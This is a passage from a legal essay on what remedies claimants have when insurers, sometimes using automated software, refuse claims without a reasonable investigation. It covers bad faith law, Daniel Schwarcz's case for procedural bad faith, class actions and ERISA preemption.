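Australian courts require less from the claimant. In *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), the High Court of Australia unanimously explained when an error is serious enough to undo a decision. As AUSPUBLAW's *What If* explains, the claimant must show a realistic possibility that the decision could have been different without the error. Clayton Utz's *Clearing the air* stresses that this threshold isn't onerous and that the claimant doesn't have to show the result would have changed. The High Court had already set a low threshold for unfair procedures in *Nathanson*, a visa cancellation case, where it allowed "reasonable conjecture" about what might have happened (NSW Bar Association,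 2022).

Judges don't put percentages on these tests, but an example shows how much they differ. Suppose 1,000 people lose claims worth $6,000 each without a hearing, and a hearing would have correctly reversed 10% of the refusals. For each person, an English court could well find it highly likely that a hearing would have made no difference. An Australian court would probably treat a one in ten chance as realistic and order a new decision. At $400 a hearing, the Australian approach costs $400,000 and restores $600,000 to 100 people, but the other 900 hearings change nothing. If a hearing would have reversed only 1% of the refusals, the same $400,000 would restore $60,000, and the English approach would look more sensible.

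If a public authority had refused Brandt's claim, she would probably fail both tests, because any plumber would have found weeks of corrosion. But a court can't know this until somebody inspects the pipe, and an authority that skipped the inspection shouldn't be able to assume what it would have found.

### What a regulator can penalise

An insurance regulator doesn't have to show that the insurer wrongly refused any claim. Under the NAIC's model act, as quoted in LexBlog's *Insurance Industry's Use of AI* (2026), refusing to pay "without conducting a reasonable investigation" is an unfair practice. Brandt's insurer did this, whether or not it owed her money. In many states, though, one such refusal isn't enough for a penalty.

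The fines may not deter a large insurer. Under the NAIC's model, they are limited to $1,000 per violation and $250,000 in total, even for flagrant violations, though states set their own amounts. The $250,000 limit is about a tenth of what Cigna once expected to save each year by adding a single test to PxDx. An order to reopen past refusals would probably deter an insurer more, and it would also help claimants, who don't receive the fines.

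### Bad faith in most states

Brandt would need another legal basis to get damages, and the obvious one is bad faith. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, explains in *Distributing Risk in an Age of AI* (2026) why courts developed it. Under ordinary contract law, an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim risks little more than having to pay what it owed. If the customer gives up, the insurer keeps the money. Courts therefore allow extra damages when the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing. One common test is whether the claim was "fairly debatable", meaning reasonable people could disagree about it. Many states also require proof that the insurer knew its refusal was baseless or recklessly ignored the possibility.

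According to Schwarcz, a customer in almost every state must show at least that the insurer was wrong about coverage. Even that wasn't enough in *Bellville v. Farm Bureau Mutual Insurance Co* (2005). Roger Bellville's wife died when their motorcycle hit a turning car, and his insurer refused to pay the $270,000 he demanded, partly because a police report blamed him for the crash. One jury awarded him $300,000 under the policy, and another found that the insurer had acted in bad faith. The Iowa Supreme Court overturned the bad-faith verdict because the value of the claim was fairly debatable. It held that a poor investigation can help prove that an insurer should have known its reasons were bad, but isn't bad faith by itself if the insurer had a reasonable basis for refusing.

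Alabama's rule is similar. In *Walker v. Life Insurance Company of North America* (Eleventh Circuit, 2023), an insurer had stopped paying a woman's disability benefits. A jury awarded her $160,342 for breach of contract, but her bad faith claim failed because medical reports had given the insurer an arguable reason to stop. In Alabama, even a claim that the insurer failed to investigate requires showing that it breached the contract and had no arguable reason not to pay. Brandt could not show a breach, since her insurer never owed her the money.

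### Washington's exception

A few states allow a claim like hers. In *Coventry Associates v. American States Insurance Company*, decided by the Washington Supreme Court in 1998, a mudslide had damaged an apartment complex under construction. The adjuster read two of the policy's six forms, looked only at a collapsed retaining wall and refused the claim. The policy didn't cover the loss, but for the appeal the insurer conceded that it had investigated in bad faith. It argued that customers pay premiums for insurance, not for investigations.

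The judges replied that the insurer both sets the conditions for claims and assesses the claims, so its customers are entitled to fair treatment as well as payment. But they refused to make the insurer cover the loss or return part of the premium. Coventry could recover only the losses it proved, such as the cost of hiring engineers to do the insurer's job, and the general damages available for a civil wrong.

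In *St. Paul Fire and Marine Ins. Co. v. Onvia, Inc* (2008), the Washington Supreme Court extended this rule to liability insurance. It also confirmed that a customer can sue under the state's consumer protection law over a breach of the claims-handling rules, even if the policy doesn't cover the loss.

Arizona takes a similar view. In *Deese v. State Farm* (1992), which the Washington judges discussed, a jury found that an insurer had not broken its contract but still awarded the customer damages for bad faith. Arizona's highest court upheld the award. PropertyCasualty360's *Defenses to the Tort of Bad Faith* (2015) quotes a later ruling that showing a claim was fairly debatable isn't always a defence. A jury can still consider whether the insurer handled the claim unreasonably and knew it.

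If Brandt lived in Washington and had paid a plumber $400 for the inspection her insurer skipped, she could try to recover the $400 and perhaps something for distress, but not the cost of her floor. This seems about right as compensation, since it covers the losses the unfair process caused her. However, few people would sue over $400, and a claimant who accepted the refusal might have no loss to prove.

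### Schwarcz's case for procedural bad faith

Schwarcz argues that courts should give procedure much more weight, and should treat heavily automated refusals without meaningful human review as strong evidence of bad faith. He thinks such refusals harm claimants even when they are correct. It is an indignity for the claimant to have her loss judged without any person considering it. She also has no real voice, since uploading documents to a portal isn't the same as explaining her situation to someone who can respond. The insurer has also failed to treat her as its promise of protection implied it would, at a time when she is vulnerable. Secrecy makes these harms worse, because she often can't tell whether a person was involved.

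He suggests that courts could either follow Washington and let people sue over an automated refusal without showing that it was wrong, or treat the lack of review as initial evidence of recklessness under the existing test. Only the first option would help Brandt, because in most states the existing test also requires the decision to have been wrong.

Schwarcz compares automated refusals with a criminal case, *Rosales-Mireles v. United States* (2018), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges should ordinarily correct a sentence based on a miscalculated guideline range, even though the trial judge could impose the same sentence again. The comparison shows that a recommendation can distort a decision even when a person formally makes it. It is less helpful for refusals that were plainly correct, because a defendant challenging such a sentence must still show a reasonable probability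 that it would have been different.

#### The objections

One objection is that the market can deal with the problem, since customers who dislike automated refusals can choose another insurer and others can enjoy lower premiums. Schwarcz replies that people can't find out how insurers handle claims before they buy, and rarely think about it. An insurer that treats people badly also reduces trust in its competitors, harm that it doesn't suffer itself. His reply is convincing, because some of Cigna's patients couldn't establish whether PxDx had refused their claims even after they sued.

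Schwarcz takes concerns about cost and accuracy more seriously. More lawsuits would probably raise premiums, and reviewers sometimes overrule software that was right. He accepts both points but thinks fairer treatment may be worth these drawbacks. He notes that no insurer seems to advertise cheaper cover with fully automated decisions. This is weak evidence, because a company wouldn't normally advertise an unattractive feature even if many customers would accept it for a discount.

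His better answer is the compromise discussed earlier, in which software may pay claims in full but only people may refuse them. According to Schwarcz, the insurer Lemonade had fully automated about 55% of its approvals by the end of 2025.

Uncertainty for courts is a harder problem. Whether a review was meaningful is a question of fact, so cases would be slow and expensive, and insurers with fair procedures might settle to avoid them. Schwarcz concedes that no institution has defined meaningful review well. He proposes that courts condemn the extreme cases first and work out the rest gradually. Judges often develop the law this way, but an insurer designing a system today might wait years to learn whether two minutes of review per file was enough. A state could reduce the uncertainty by accepting good results on test cases with known answers as evidence of a real review.

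Proof of harm is another obstacle. The courts in *Carey* and *Coventry* refused to presume that an unfair process had hurt anyone, and Schwarcz acknowledges that people sometimes feel heard by AI systems. He answers that someone who asks a chatbot for advice keeps control of her own life, while an insurer decides whether a claimant gets her money. This is plausible, but researchers could test it by asking people whose claims were refused how they felt about the process, then comparing the answers of those whose claims a person reviewed with the answers of those whose claims only software handled.

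No one seems to have published a detailed criticism of the essay yet. Property Insurance Coverage Law, which is written for policyholders, supports the essay and urges policyholders to ask which tools an insurer used and whether the adjuster had authority to disagree with the software. In 1996, the economist and lawyer Alan Sykes questioned the general case for bad faith law, and Schwarcz cites his work when discussing the market objection.

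### Why procedural claims suit class actions

An American court will usually allow a class action for damages only if the questions that members share matter more than those particular to each member. Suppose an insurer used one program to refuse 10,000 claims. A court would have to examine 10,000 losses to find out which refusals were wrong, but it could start with one set of instructions and logs to find out whether anyone reviewed them. Schwarcz therefore expects procedural claims to be easier to combine, and counts this among the reasons that insurance might become more expensive. Zelle LLP's *AI Tools and Bad Faith Risk in Insurance Claim Handling* warns that plaintiffs may challenge the AI-driven process as well as the outcome, and seek invasive discovery into how insurers handle claims.

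Combining claims also changes the insurer's incentives. If it saves $100 a claim by skipping review, it saves $1 million on 10,000 claims. Hardly anyone would sue alone for $100, but a class action that recovered $100 for each claimant would cancel the saving. If each claimant recovered only one dollar, as in *Carey*, the insurer would pay $10,000 and keep $990,000.

A class action can still fail for members who weren't harmed. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The U.S. Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them couldn't claim damages in federal court over the flags, because the company had not sent their reports to anyone. A person whose claim an insurer correctly refused may face the same objection, that the error did them no harm. The families suing UnitedHealth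 can answer with their argument that every member overpaid for a plan without the promised review.

### Employer health plans

State bad faith law can't help the more than 150 million Americans whose health cover comes from employer plans under ERISA. In *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987), an injured worker sued an insurer that had repeatedly stopped and restarted his disability benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA overrode his state bad faith claim. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), two patients sued under a Texas law requiring insurers to take ordinary care, saying that their plans' refusals to cover recommended treatment had injured them. The Court held that ERISA overrode these claims too, because they were about a refusal of plan benefits, whatever state law called them.

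ERISA allows members to recover benefits they are owed, but not damages for how the plan handled the claim. A court has two main ways of responding to a bad procedure:

- It can examine the refusal less deferentially. If a plan gives its administrator discretion, judges normally overturn only unreasonable decisions. In *Halo v. Yale Health Plan* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a plan that breaks the federal claims rules generally loses this deference, unless the failure was inadvertent and harmless.
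- It can send the claim back for a new decision. If the plan had been paying a benefit and stopped it unfairly, the court may restore the payments, as another appeals court did in *Hackett v. Xerox* (2003).

A closer look or a second decision does little for someone whose claim the plan correctly refused, since either should produce the same answer. Courts also limit who can get a second decision. In *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, a trial judge found that the company had used overly restrictive guidelines for mental health and addiction treatment, and ordered it to reconsider about 67,000 claims. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order in 2023 because class members had to show that they might be entitled to benefits under the correct standard, and some had not. This requirement resembles Australia's realistic possibility test, but it is much harder to satisfy for thousands of people at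 once than for one person.

Schwarcz therefore argues that Congress or federal regulators would have to provide a remedy for people in employer plans. The Department of Labor, which writes the ERISA claims rules, might be able to do part of this without new legislation by requiring plans to record who reviewed each refusal and what they read. Members still couldn't claim damages for a bad procedure, but the records would give them evidence to show a court that the plan's decision deserved no deference.
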